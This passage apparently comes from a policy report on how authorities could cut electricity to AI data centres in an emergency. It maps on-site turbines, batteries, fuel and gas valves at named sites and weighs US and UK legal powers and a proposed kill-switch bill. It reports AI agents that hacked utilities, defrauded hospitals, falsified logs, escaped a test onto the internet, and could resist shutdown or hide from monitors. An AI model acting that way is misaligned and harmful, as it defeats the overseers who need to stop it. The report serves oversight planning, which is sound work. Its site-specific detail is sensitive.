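| 50 MW | 13,500 litres | 4 days | No limit |
| 25 MW | 6,750 litres | 8 days | No limit |

Blocking fuel deliveries is necessary if nobody can stop the generators, but it takes two days to affect a site with full tanks, and a week or more if the operator cuts the load. Engines burn somewhat more fuel per kilowatt-hour at light load, but an operator can avoid most of that by turning some of them off.

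A planner also has to check whether "100 MW" refers to the whole site or only its computers, because companies and researchers often quote the power of the computers alone. Meier and colleagues cite an industry average of 1.56 for the ratio of a whole site's electricity use to that of its computers, and 1.09 for Google's sites. With 100 MW of computers, running the whole site for 48 hours would take about 2 million litres of fuel at the average ratio and 1.4 million at Google's.

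### Sites that generate their own electricity

At some sites the grid is not the main supply. The industry calls generation on the customer's side of the electricity meter "behind-the-meter", though Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) explain in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that companies use this and related terms loosely. The effect of a power cut-off depends on how the site is wired. Some sites take grid and local power in parallel, and others have no grid connection. A third kind has what looks like an ordinary grid connection, but the site can't import power through it. The local plant feeds the data centre and may export its surplus. Opening the grid link there stops any exports but leaves the computers with their usual supply.

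A large minority of planned American sites will generate their own power. In mid-2026, Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 59 data centres with about 90 GW of planned behind-the-meter capacity, more than 25% of all planned data centre capacity in the United States. Developers had announced 92% of those projects since the start of 2025. Cleanview's February edition had counted 46 sites and 56 GW, about 30% of the planned total, so planned behind-the-meter capacity grew quickly, but its share of the total did not.

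Many of these plans will not be carried out. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) reports a projection by the analysts Enverus that on-site generation will serve 22.5 GW of new American data centres between 2026 and 2030. That is a quarter of the capacity Thomas counted, but about 36% of all the capacity that would be built. Only about 2 GW was operating in mid-2026, across four projects, and Thomas expected about 3 GW by the end of the year. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* projects a total of 5 to 13 GW at the end of 2027, depending on delays. A shutdown plan written today would need to cover only a few such sites, but they include some of the largest AI sites in the world.

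The best-known are those of Elon Musk's company xAI around Memphis, Tennessee. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* estimates from satellite images that Colossus 1 has 300 MW of grid power, 12 gas turbines that can produce about 198 MW, and 119 Tesla Megapacks, container-sized batteries with a combined output of about 120 MW. If each Megapack stores about 4 MWh, as recent models do, the batteries could sustain that output for roughly four hours, far longer than an ordinary UPS could. If the utility opened its breakers, the turbines could still supply about two-fifths of the power that the grid and turbines provide together.

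In May 2026 Colossus 2 had no grid power, so the utility had no breaker to open. All the site's electricity came from an estimated 59 turbines, with a total capacity of 1.3 GW, at a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi. Medium-voltage lines carry it across the state border to the computers. xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed and operated the first 27 turbines, according to a complaint filed by Earthjustice (2026), while Cleanview names Solaris Energy Infrastructure as the main rental partner. When campaigners asked a court to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. The breakers on those private lines may be the closest equivalent to a single switch for the site. However, SemiAnalysis shows Megapack batteries near the data centre, between those breakers and the computers, so opening the breakers might not cut all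 the power immediately.

Stargate Abilene in Texas was to begin with ten gas turbines producing 360 MW, according to Latitude Media, and Epoch AI describes a plan to add grid power as the site grew. Its computers can now draw about 824 MW. If the site lost grid power, any available turbines could supply less than half of that, and whoever controls the switchgear would decide which buildings stay on.

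Other sites have so many generators that stopping them one at a time would be slow. Holbrook and colleagues describe an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that was about to open in September 2026 with no grid connection and more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. Some developers have chosen fuel cells, which make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. A site with hundreds of engines or fuel cells may still depend on one or two gas pipelines. More than 80% of announced on-site generation would use natural gas, according to S&P Global, so closing a gas valve is the most common substitute for opening the utility's breaker.

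Closing the gas valve may not be enough to cut a site's power. The Sterling data centre that ran its backup generators for a day in July has no grid connection. Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* lists eight gas turbines, which run on pipeline gas and normally power the site, and 51 diesel generators. When the turbines went down, the diesels started, and the computers could stay on. Shutting off the site's gas would have the same result. Two of the diesels are black-start units, small generators that can restart the turbines without outside electricity, so the operator could bring the whole site back alone once the gas returned.

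A data centre may also draw on an existing power station next door. Holbrook and colleagues cite Freestone County, Texas, where regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data centre. Under the two arrangements of this kind approved by May 2026, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, can tell the data centre to reduce its consumption or switch to backup, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes. This gives ERCOT real control over the supply, but the data centre can comply by starting its own generators.

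The control points that can replace the utility's breaker belong to different companies, and each leaves something running:

| Control point | Who usually controls it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Generator or turbine controls | The data centre's operator, or a power contractor | Batteries, the grid supply, any generators on separate controls |
| Breakers on a private line from a plant | The plant's owner or the data centre's operator | Batteries and backup diesels at the data centre |
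| Gas valve | The pipeline company, or the developer if it owns the line | Gas already in the pipe, stored gas, diesels |
| Fuel deliveries | Fuel suppliers and hauliers | Everything, until the tanks are empty |
| Breakers between the UPS and the racks | The data centre's operator | Racks with their own batteries |

The power contractor is the easiest to overlook. Holbrook and colleagues describe firms such as VoltaGrid, which own the generators, sell the electricity under long contracts and can truck in compressed gas before a pipeline is ready. Williams and Solaris are growing in the same business, and the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy does most of the installation and maintenance on its own equipment. The staff who know how to stop the plant may therefore work for neither the utility nor the data centre. The owner of the gas line also varies. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe filed for the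 16-inch pipeline to the power plant.

The breakers between the UPS and the racks, in the last row of the table, have a clear advantage because power from every source, whether grid, turbine or diesel, has to pass through them. But they are inside the building and under the operator's control, so they help only if the operator cooperates or somebody else can get in.

### AI halls with less backup than a bank's

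Some of the largest AI sites would be easier to switch off than an ordinary data centre. Unlike a bank's systems, a training run can tolerate an interruption. The operator periodically saves a snapshot of the work, called a checkpoint, and after a power failure the run resumes from the last one. Meier and colleagues report that AI training centres typically have no uninterruptible power supply (UPS) for their computers, because the batteries would cost more than the lost work is worth.

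Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company chose a data centre site near Atlanta with a highly reliable grid supply, so it could do without on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate power connections for its AI chips. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the computers there can draw 636 MW. Disconnecting the site from the grid should come close to cutting all power to those chips.

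This is a good reason not to dismiss the utility's breaker, but it applies only in some situations. Microsoft's description covers only the AI chips. Checkpoints normally go to storage that has a UPS, and the network equipment may have one too, so the weights might still be reachable. Microsoft also mentions on-site energy storage for smoothing out swings in power, and a planner would need to know whether it could run the chips even briefly. A planner also can't assume that a site has no backup power because it does AI work. Epoch AI found that plans for one data centre in Anthropic's Project Rainier included 238 diesel emergency generators.

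Sites without backup power are the easiest to shut down, but most are the wrong targets for stopping the rented agent in the Brown University case, which runs in a colocation building with batteries and generators. A training centre without backup is the best target for stopping a dangerous training run or a model that needs a very large cluster. Planners should identify these centres separately, because the utility may be able to stop the computers there within seconds and without help.

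### What to find out before an emergency

Public records can provide a first draft of the inventory. Thomas found that air quality permits often list the exact turbine models and capacities at a site, and Epoch AI's database adds satellite images. These sources show only what a company had permission to install or what was visible on one day. At Southaven, the groups suing xAI believed there were 33 turbines, the state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May. Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts* found that only one data centre with on-site power had published enough to show whether it had meaningful spare generation. An engineer therefore has to visit the site to check the draft against the equipment.

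For each site, the planner should have answers to these questions:

- **Grid connections.** Where does each incoming line enter, who owns its breakers, and can that company open them remotely? Is there a second line from another substation?
- **Load.** How much do the computers and the whole site draw today, building by building and tenant by tenant?
- **UPS.** Which racks have battery backup, how long would it last at full load and at a tenth of it, and where are the breakers on its output side? Are there batteries inside the racks?
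- **Large batteries.** What is their output in megawatts and their storage in megawatt-hours, and on which side of the main breakers do they connect?
- **Generators.** How many are there, what fuel do they use, and does each have an emergency stop? Which ones can restart the site without the grid?
- **Stored fuel.** How many litres are in the tanks now, who delivers more, and how many tankers can unload in a day?
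- **Gas.** How many pipelines serve the site, who can close each valve, and is there gas stored on site or arriving by truck?
- **Neighbouring plants.** Which private lines bring in power from a plant, solar farm or battery next door, and do any cross a state or national border?
- **People.** Who can operate each control at three in the morning, which company employs them, and can they do it by hand if the computer network is compromised?
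- **Equipment that must stay on.** Which circuits feed fire protection, emergency lighting and other tenants, and can staff separate them from the AI hardware?
- **Proof.** Which meter on the computers' side of the UPS would show that they had stopped, and who can read it without using the site's own network?
- **Date.** When did somebody last check these answers on site, and what has the operator installed since?

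## Who could order a cut in the United States

An inventory of a site's power sources shows a planner which companies control the breakers, engines and gas valves, but compelling those companies to cut the power requires legal authority. No American statute expressly allows an official to switch off a data centre because of the AI running there, so the planner has to consider how far laws made for other purposes would apply. The table compares the main candidates. The times are for issuing an order, not for carrying it out.

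| Power | Who may use it, and when | Whom it binds | Speed | Could it stop on-site generators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | The Energy Department, in an electricity emergency | Owners and operators of power plants and lines | Hours | Probably not |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The Energy Department, once the president has identified a grid security emergency | Owners, operators and users of critical grid equipment | Hours to days | Arguably |
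| Defense Production Act | The president or a department, for national defence | Almost any business | Days | Arguably |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president, in a declared emergency with a foreign source | Anyone under US jurisdiction dealing in property with a foreign interest | Days | Only if there is a foreign interest |
| Communications Act, section 706 | The president, in a war or threat of war | Owners of communication facilities | Hours to days | No |
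| Export controls | The Commerce Department, for national security | Exporters of controlled technology | Hours | No |
| State emergency laws | The governor, in a declared disaster | People and property in the state | Hours | In some states |
| Utility rules | The utility, for non-payment or a dangerous condition | The customer | Hours to weeks | No |
| Court order | A judge, at the request of the government or a victim | The parties and those acting with them | Hours to months | Yes, if it covers whoever controls them |

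### Powers over the grid

The Energy Department's main emergency power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. It applies in wartime, or in an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, "or other causes". The department can act without notice or a hearing. It can require temporary connections and whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" it thinks will best meet the emergency.

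The department can use this power quickly. In February 2021 it granted a request from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, on the day it arrived. In an executive order of April 2025, the president told the department to speed up its procedures further when a grid operator expects to have to interrupt supply to save the whole grid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. The orders are temporary, but the department can renew them, and one set was in force from June 2017 to March 2019. A company that objects must ask the department to reconsider before it can go to a federal appeals court. Neither step automatically suspends the order.

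Section 202(c) is a power to order the supply of electricity, which makes it difficult to use for a cut. A government lawyer could argue that directing delivery includes directing it away from a customer, and that "other causes" covers a rogue AI. Both arguments are weak. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those before it, which here are all causes of a power shortage. Another part of the section requires utilities to plan for shortages without "undue prejudice or disadvantage" to anyone they serve, which is hard to reconcile with singling out one customer.

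The Energy Department used section 202(c) on data centres in January 2026, during Winter Storm Fern. Its orders allowed grid operators, including ERCOT, to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites before imposing blackouts. This is the nearest federal precedent for an emergency order that affects a data centre's on-site equipment. Federal regulations apply section 202(c) to any entity that owns or operates generation, transmission or distribution facilities, and a data centre with 50 diesel engines plausibly qualifies. But the orders were for turning generators on, and that power doesn't obviously extend to forbidding their use.

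Texas law does provide for disconnection. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies to customers with a load of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that allows the utility to cut their supply when ERCOT orders load shedding. In a grid emergency, ERCOT can also tell large customers to use their backup generation or reduce their load. News reports called the disconnection requirement a kill switch. The same equipment would work in an emergency caused by a rogue AI, but the legal authority to use it depends on a shortage of electricity. As with the Fern orders, a site can comply by switching to its own generators.

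Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, is a better fit if the AI system is attacking the grid. The president must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. The law defines this as the occurrence or imminent danger of certain events that harm the reliability of critical electric infrastructure. These events include a physical attack, a solar storm, and a malicious act using electronic communication that disrupts essential computers or networks. The energy secretary may then order any emergency measures the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore reliability. Unlike orders under section 202(c), these measures aren't limited to making connections and supplying power, so they could include disconnecting a customer.

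The order can bind users of critical electric infrastructure as well as its owners and operators. A data centre that takes hundreds of megawatts from the high-voltage network is arguably a user, so the secretary might be able to order it to stop its own generators too. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it if the president makes a new finding. If obeying the order forces a company to break another rule under the Federal Power Act, that does not count as a violation, though the company can still be sued for gross negligence.

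The rented agent in the Brown University case had got into the systems of several utilities. If investigators found it preparing to open breakers at substations, the president could reasonably declare a grid security emergency, and the secretary could order measures against the building it was running in. But the building's operator may not count as a user of the bulk-power system that the section protects, because a colocation building normally takes its power from a local distribution network, which is outside that system. It is also unclear whether software can commit a "malicious act" when no person intended the attack, since Congress was thinking of human attackers when it wrote the phrase.

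Section 215A wouldn't apply if the agent only stole money from hospitals, because the section exists to protect the grid.

### Powers over industry, foreign property and communications

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defence, which Congress has defined to include protecting critical infrastructure. Under the government's regulations, an allocation can be a directive that prohibits the use of particular materials, services or facilities. In principle, such a directive could cover a data centre's computers, generators and fuel.

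The government has closed businesses this way before. In October 1942 the War Production Board shut most of the country's gold mines to free miners and equipment for metals that the war effort needed more. It used a wartime allocation power that was the forerunner of the one in the 1950 Act. But an allocation moves something scarce from one use to another, whereas a government facing a rogue AI would want the computers to stand idle, and a judge might well say that this isn't allocation. Congress also has to renew this part of the Act from time to time, so a planner would need to check that it is in force.

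The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. The president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and can then prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. These powers could be useful against a foreign company running an AI system in the United States. If the Treasury put the company on its sanctions list, American suppliers, possibly including its electricity supplier, would have to stop doing business with it. To use the act against an American company's model running on American-owned hardware, the government would have to find both a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property.

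The Act also bars controls on "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that an AI model and its outputs arguably fall in that category. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to read the Act broadly, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026 that it did not authorise tariffs. Declaring an emergency does not create a power to disconnect anybody either. The bulk-power system emergency that the president declared in 2026, for example, concerned foreign-made grid equipment, according to Breached.company (2026).

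Section 706 of the Communications Act is sometimes called an internet kill switch. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls the president's authority under it sweeping and says it applies in wartime or a national emergency. Under the U.S. Code, a national emergency is enough for the president to close radio stations and certain transmitting devices. But the president can close "any facility or station for wire communication", which would include the cables and exchanges that carry internet traffic, only after proclaiming that there is a war or a threat of war involving the United States.

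An accident at an American AI company seems unlikely to meet that test, though an attack by a foreign state's system might. Even then, section 706 would be better suited to cutting a site's network connections than its power. A building where carriers connect to one another is plausibly a facility for wire communication, but a hall of AI servers isn't one merely because it has an internet connection. The penalties are also outdated. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000, although an offender who intends to injure the United States can go to prison for 20 years.

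### The order that withdrew Fable 5

The US government came closest to switching off an AI model when it used export controls, which normally govern what companies may send abroad. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, anywhere, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Officials had heard of a way round Fable's safeguards that they believed made the model useful for cyberattacks. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026) called the practical effect a global kill switch.

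The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately, without prior public consultation, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) described the breadth of this one as unprecedented. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the letter extended laws on transferring technology to the mere use of a model.

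The legal dispute is about whether using a model counts as exporting it. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter itself applied to every foreign national. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that somebody who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the weights or the source code, and the Commerce Department's own rules have not treated merely potential access to technology as a "release". The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a huge number of those answers. The essay compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from the version that computers run. Although that is also possible, it hasn't led Commerce to apply its rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States to that version.

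Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and finds the legal framework plausible at first sight. Export law might cover the weights themselves and perhaps specific dangerous outputs, but it is far from clear that the law covers all remote use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, because they hadn't traditionally covered it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls later that month, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. According to Tech Policy Press, it is still unsettled how export controls apply to models on American servers.

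The order still had a lasting effect, because it showed AI companies what the government might do if they declined to cooperate with its supposedly voluntary arrangements for reviewing new models. The Center for American Progress sees these arrangements as an emerging licensing system that is voluntary in name only. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration still hadn't published the framework.

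Unlike a power cut, the order only restricted who could use the models. It didn't require Anthropic to switch off any servers, and American employees could lawfully have kept running Fable 5 inside the company. The order also worked only because Anthropic controlled the models and obeyed. A letter to Anthropic would not have stopped someone else from running the same models on stolen weights in another building.

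### Governors, building inspectors and utilities

Some governors have wider emergency powers over private property than the president. The Texas Disaster Act allows the governor to commandeer or use any private property when necessary to cope with a disaster, and its definition of a disaster includes a "cybersecurity event". In Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the country, a governor who has declared an emergency can restrict the use and distribution of fuel, goods and services. Powers like these could cover a data centre's generators, diesel tanks and internal breakers, which most of the federal laws do not cover.

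Legislators wrote state disaster laws with floods and hurricanes in mind, and a company could argue that commandeering means using property to deal with a disaster, not switching it off. Texas has to compensate owners of commandeered property. A governor's authority also ends at the state line. At xAI's Colossus 2, the turbines are in Mississippi and the computers are in Tennessee, so Mississippi's governor could stop the main supply but couldn't send anyone to check the computers. Even so, in a state with a broad disaster law, a governor's order looks stronger than any order the Energy Department could issue against a system that isn't attacking the grid.

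The International Building Code, a model code that most states have adopted in some form, lets a local building official authorise the disconnection of a building's utility service in an emergency "where necessary to eliminate an immediate hazard to life ...". Read literally, this wording could cover an AI system attacking hospitals. But the code is about hazards such as unsafe wiring, gas leaks and collapsing walls, and few city officials would want to be the first to apply it to software. The provision covers only utility service, so batteries and generators would keep supplying the data centre.

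A utility has a duty to serve customers on published terms, called a tariff, which the state's utility commission approves. Tariffs and commission rules normally allow a utility to disconnect a customer who hasn't paid, after giving notice, and to disconnect at once in a dangerous situation. The Texas commission's rules, for example, permit disconnection without notice for as long as a known dangerous condition exists. The usual example is faulty equipment. A utility that decided for itself that a customer's software was a dangerous condition would risk a complaint to the commission and a claim for damages.

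This is probably the easiest gap to close. A commission could approve a tariff clause that permits disconnection when a named public official orders it, and new data centres would accept the clause as a condition of connection. A utility would then know that its contract allowed it to open the breakers. The official would still need separate legal authority to give the order, though, and a commission generally can't regulate a generator that a customer owns and uses only for itself.

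### Going to court

Colgan and colleagues consider going to court the realistic route if private firms won't act. Its main advantage is that a judge can direct an order at whoever controls the equipment, including the data centre's operator and the contractor that runs its turbines. Under the federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable injury. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it.

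Courts have done something similar to stop malicious software. In April 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut allowed the Justice Department to take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and to send the infected machines a command to stop. The government relied partly on a statute that lets the attorney general seek an injunction against continuing fraud. The rented agent's disguised consulting fees would look like fraud, but fraud requires intent, and the firm running the agent believed the agent's false logs. If the firm kept running the agent after investigators showed it the evidence, it would have trouble claiming innocence.

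A search warrant may be quicker. Prosecutors can apply to a magistrate by telephone and need to show only that evidence of a crime is probably at the address, not that the owner did anything wrong. Agents can then unplug the servers and take them away. In April 2009 the FBI seized equipment from Core IP Networks, a data centre operator in Dallas, and the company said nearly 50 businesses lost access to their email and data. A warrant would work for the rented agent, which occupies a few racks. Removing a gigawatt of computers would take weeks, so for a large campus the government would need an order to shut them down where they are.

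Courts can also require third parties to help. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help the FBI install a device for recording dialled numbers. Prosecutors could cite that case to get a utility or a gas supplier to assist with a shutdown. They would have to persuade the judge that the burden was reasonable, and disconnecting a customer that uses as much electricity as a city is a much greater burden than providing the FBI with a telephone line.

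The dispute over xAI's gas turbines at Southaven shows how slowly a contested case can move. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, alleging that the company was running turbines without the required Clean Air Act permits, and then asked for a preliminary injunction to stop them (Tech Policy Press). On 16 June the Justice Department moved to intervene and have the suit dismissed (Coleman 2026, *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*). In late August xAI was still opposing the injunction, warning the court that an abrupt loss of power would harm hundreds of millions of users (Benzinga 2026).

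In a loss-of-control emergency the federal government would presumably be asking for the shutdown, so four months is too pessimistic. But the defendant would make the same argument about its users, and the judge would have to weigh it. An application with evidence about hospitals and other dependent customers, and a plan for keeping them running, would be more likely to succeed within hours.

### Acting first

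People often reply that nobody would wait for a judge in a grave emergency. Colgan and colleagues accept this for threats to civilisation, and the leading case on the limits of presidential power partly supports this view.

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A district judge ruled against him on 29 April, and an appeals court suspended that ruling the next day. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the seizure was unlawful, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president the power. By then the government had held the mills for 55 days. A power cut to data centres might need to last only a few hours, so it could be over before a court ruled on it.

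Courts today usually apply Justice Jackson's concurring opinion in that case. In his view, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it, with a "zone of twilight" in between. Truman's position was weak because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. Congress has made no such decision about AI data centres, so an emergency cut would probably fall in the zone of twilight, where courts would give considerable weight to how serious and immediate the danger was. They would be less likely to uphold a lasting scheme. Just Security argued that courts would immediately stop the administration if it tried to impose compulsory licensing of AI models without statutory authority.

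However, the steel seizure was easy to carry out because it changed so little. The government appointed the companies' own presidents to manage the mills on its behalf, and the mills went on making steel. In a power cut-off, a control room engineer at a private utility would have to disconnect a customer, perhaps over that customer's objections. The engineer will first call the utility's lawyers, who will ask which law the order comes under and whether it protects the utility from a lawsuit. If the official who gave the order can't answer, the delay may be longer than the time saved by not getting a court order. The government could send federal agents to the site instead, but they would need somebody who knew the switchgear.

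Whether the government would have to pay depends partly on how it acts. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses at a mine it had seized and run during the Second World War. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court denied compensation to the owners of gold mines that the War Production Board had closed in 1942, because the government had ordered them to stop mining but had never taken possession. On these precedents, ordering an operator to shut down would cost the Treasury less than seizing the site and switching it off.

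Section 706 of the Communications Act similarly provides expressly for compensation when the government uses or controls a communication facility, but it is much less clear that the owner gets anything when the president merely closes one. An innocent tenant, such as a bank whose servers were shut off because it shared a data centre with an AI company, would have a more sympathetic claim, though the gold mine case would also count against it.

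### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would resolve some of this uncertainty, but mostly not the parts that matter for cutting power. Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" against Anthropic's models (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office). The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency CISA, a dedicated power to order a shutdown.

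The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, at American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, makes it available to others, and earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. CISA would have 90 days to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. The bill doesn't list stopping a training run among these required abilities, although CISA would have to consider a requirement for limiting a system's computing power.

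Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- There is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

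The last of these is very broad, since an AI agent that deletes the wrong files could be pursuing an unintended goal. The main safeguard is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, which is far too slow for an emergency. An agent able to copy itself in hours would have two weeks' start. The secretary could act sooner on other information, but must first determine that an incident "has occurred", after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. An imminent incident isn't enough. (Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, by contrast, covers imminent danger.)

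Once the secretary issues an order, the company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and asking doesn't suspend the order. The secretary then has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't prevent that court from suspending the order while it considers the case. Meanwhile, the company must preserve the weights, tell users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. CISA must verify compliance by audit, monitoring data or inspection.

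The fine would be up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million for defying an emergency order. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford to pay while it contested the order. CISA could impose the fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Even under the new law, the government would have to go to court to stop a company that refused to comply. The department would have to refer the matter to the attorney general, who could then ask a district court for help.

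The larger gap is that an order can bind only the covered entity. The secretary can't use it to make a utility open its breakers, a colocation operator cut power to a rack or a contractor stop its turbines. This may not matter much where the developer runs its own site, as xAI does at Memphis. The secretary may order actions that aren't on the bill's list, so if xAI met the revenue threshold, the department could plausibly order it to turn off its own computers and turbines. A developer that rents space can stop its own software but has no authority over the building.

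The bill would not apply to the rented agent. The firm running it is too small to be a covered entity and doesn't offer the agent to others. The developer of the underlying model probably is a covered entity, but it has no control over the modified agent. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it, and that criticism applies to H.R. 9917.

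### Unreleased models and the bill's prospects

It is also doubtful whether the bill would have covered the OpenAI incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the bill covers systems a company offers to third parties, but most of the activity in July came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Lieu's office nevertheless said that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

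The definitions allow two readings. If the conditions apply to each model separately, the bill does not cover an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company can use it and it has no revenue. It also does not cover a model in its first calendar year on sale, because the model earned nothing the year before. On the other reading, a company qualifies through its existing products and must then maintain a shutdown capability for all its systems above the $100 million threshold, released or not. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the first is closer to its wording.

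A second exclusion is harder to overcome. None of the four events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July attack began inside a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got onto the internet. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. CISA could settle the question of unreleased models itself, because the bill would require it to update the definitions of covered entities and covered systems by rule. It wouldn't have to update the definition of an incident, so Congress should fix that definition before passing the bill.

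The Anthropic case is uncertain for another reason. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards that had caused no deaths or large losses would count only if the government could show that the model itself had pursued an unintended goal, rather than helped a user who had one.

At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it. He would do so from a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and their party will control the House.

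California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and a narrower law the following year left the requirement out. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, by contrast, requires government restrictions on the private use of computing resources to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Stopping a dangerous system would surely be a compelling interest, but an order that cut power to a whole building to stop one tenant might not be narrow enough.

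Congress may also limit what states can do. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would as introduced bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed letting states keep more protective laws, and Lieu would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards. Neither version appears to affect a state's authority over electricity service. A state legislature could therefore extend Texas's disconnection rule from power shortages to AI emergencies without waiting for Congress.

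## Who could order a cut in the United Kingdom, the European Union and China

British ministers, unlike American officials, have a general power to make emergency law within hours, and they could use it against a single data centre. Their powers over electricity are narrower, because Parliament wrote them for shortages and threats to the grid. The table covers powers already in force.

| Power | When ministers can use it | Could they target one data centre because of what it computes? | Could it stop on-site generators? |
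|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | An emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity Act 1989, section 96 | Something threatens electricity installations or supplies | Only if the AI system is the threat | Arguably |
| Energy Act 1976 | An emergency affects fuel or electricity supplies | Only if the AI system is the cause | Yes |
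| Electricity Supply Emergency Code | Electricity is short | No | No |
| Communications Act 2003, section 132 | Public safety, public health or national security requires it | Yes, but only its network connections | No |

### Emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act allows the government to make temporary regulations when an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. An emergency can be any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes loss of life and disruption to health services, communications, or supplies of money, energy or fuel. The cause doesn't matter, so an AI system preparing to shut down hospitals could qualify.

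The monarch normally makes the regulations, on ministers' advice. If arranging that would cause serious delay, the prime minister or another senior minister can make them alone. Whoever makes the regulations must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law might be too slow or too weak.

The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. They could require a colocation operator to switch off one tenant's racks, forbid a site to run its generators, stop fuel deliveries, and require the local network company to open its breakers. They could also authorise police and engineers to enter the building. The government can confiscate property without compensation, but every measure must be proportionate and compatible with human rights law. Anyone who disobeys faces at most three months in prison or a fine, which might not deter a large company but could deter its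 managers.

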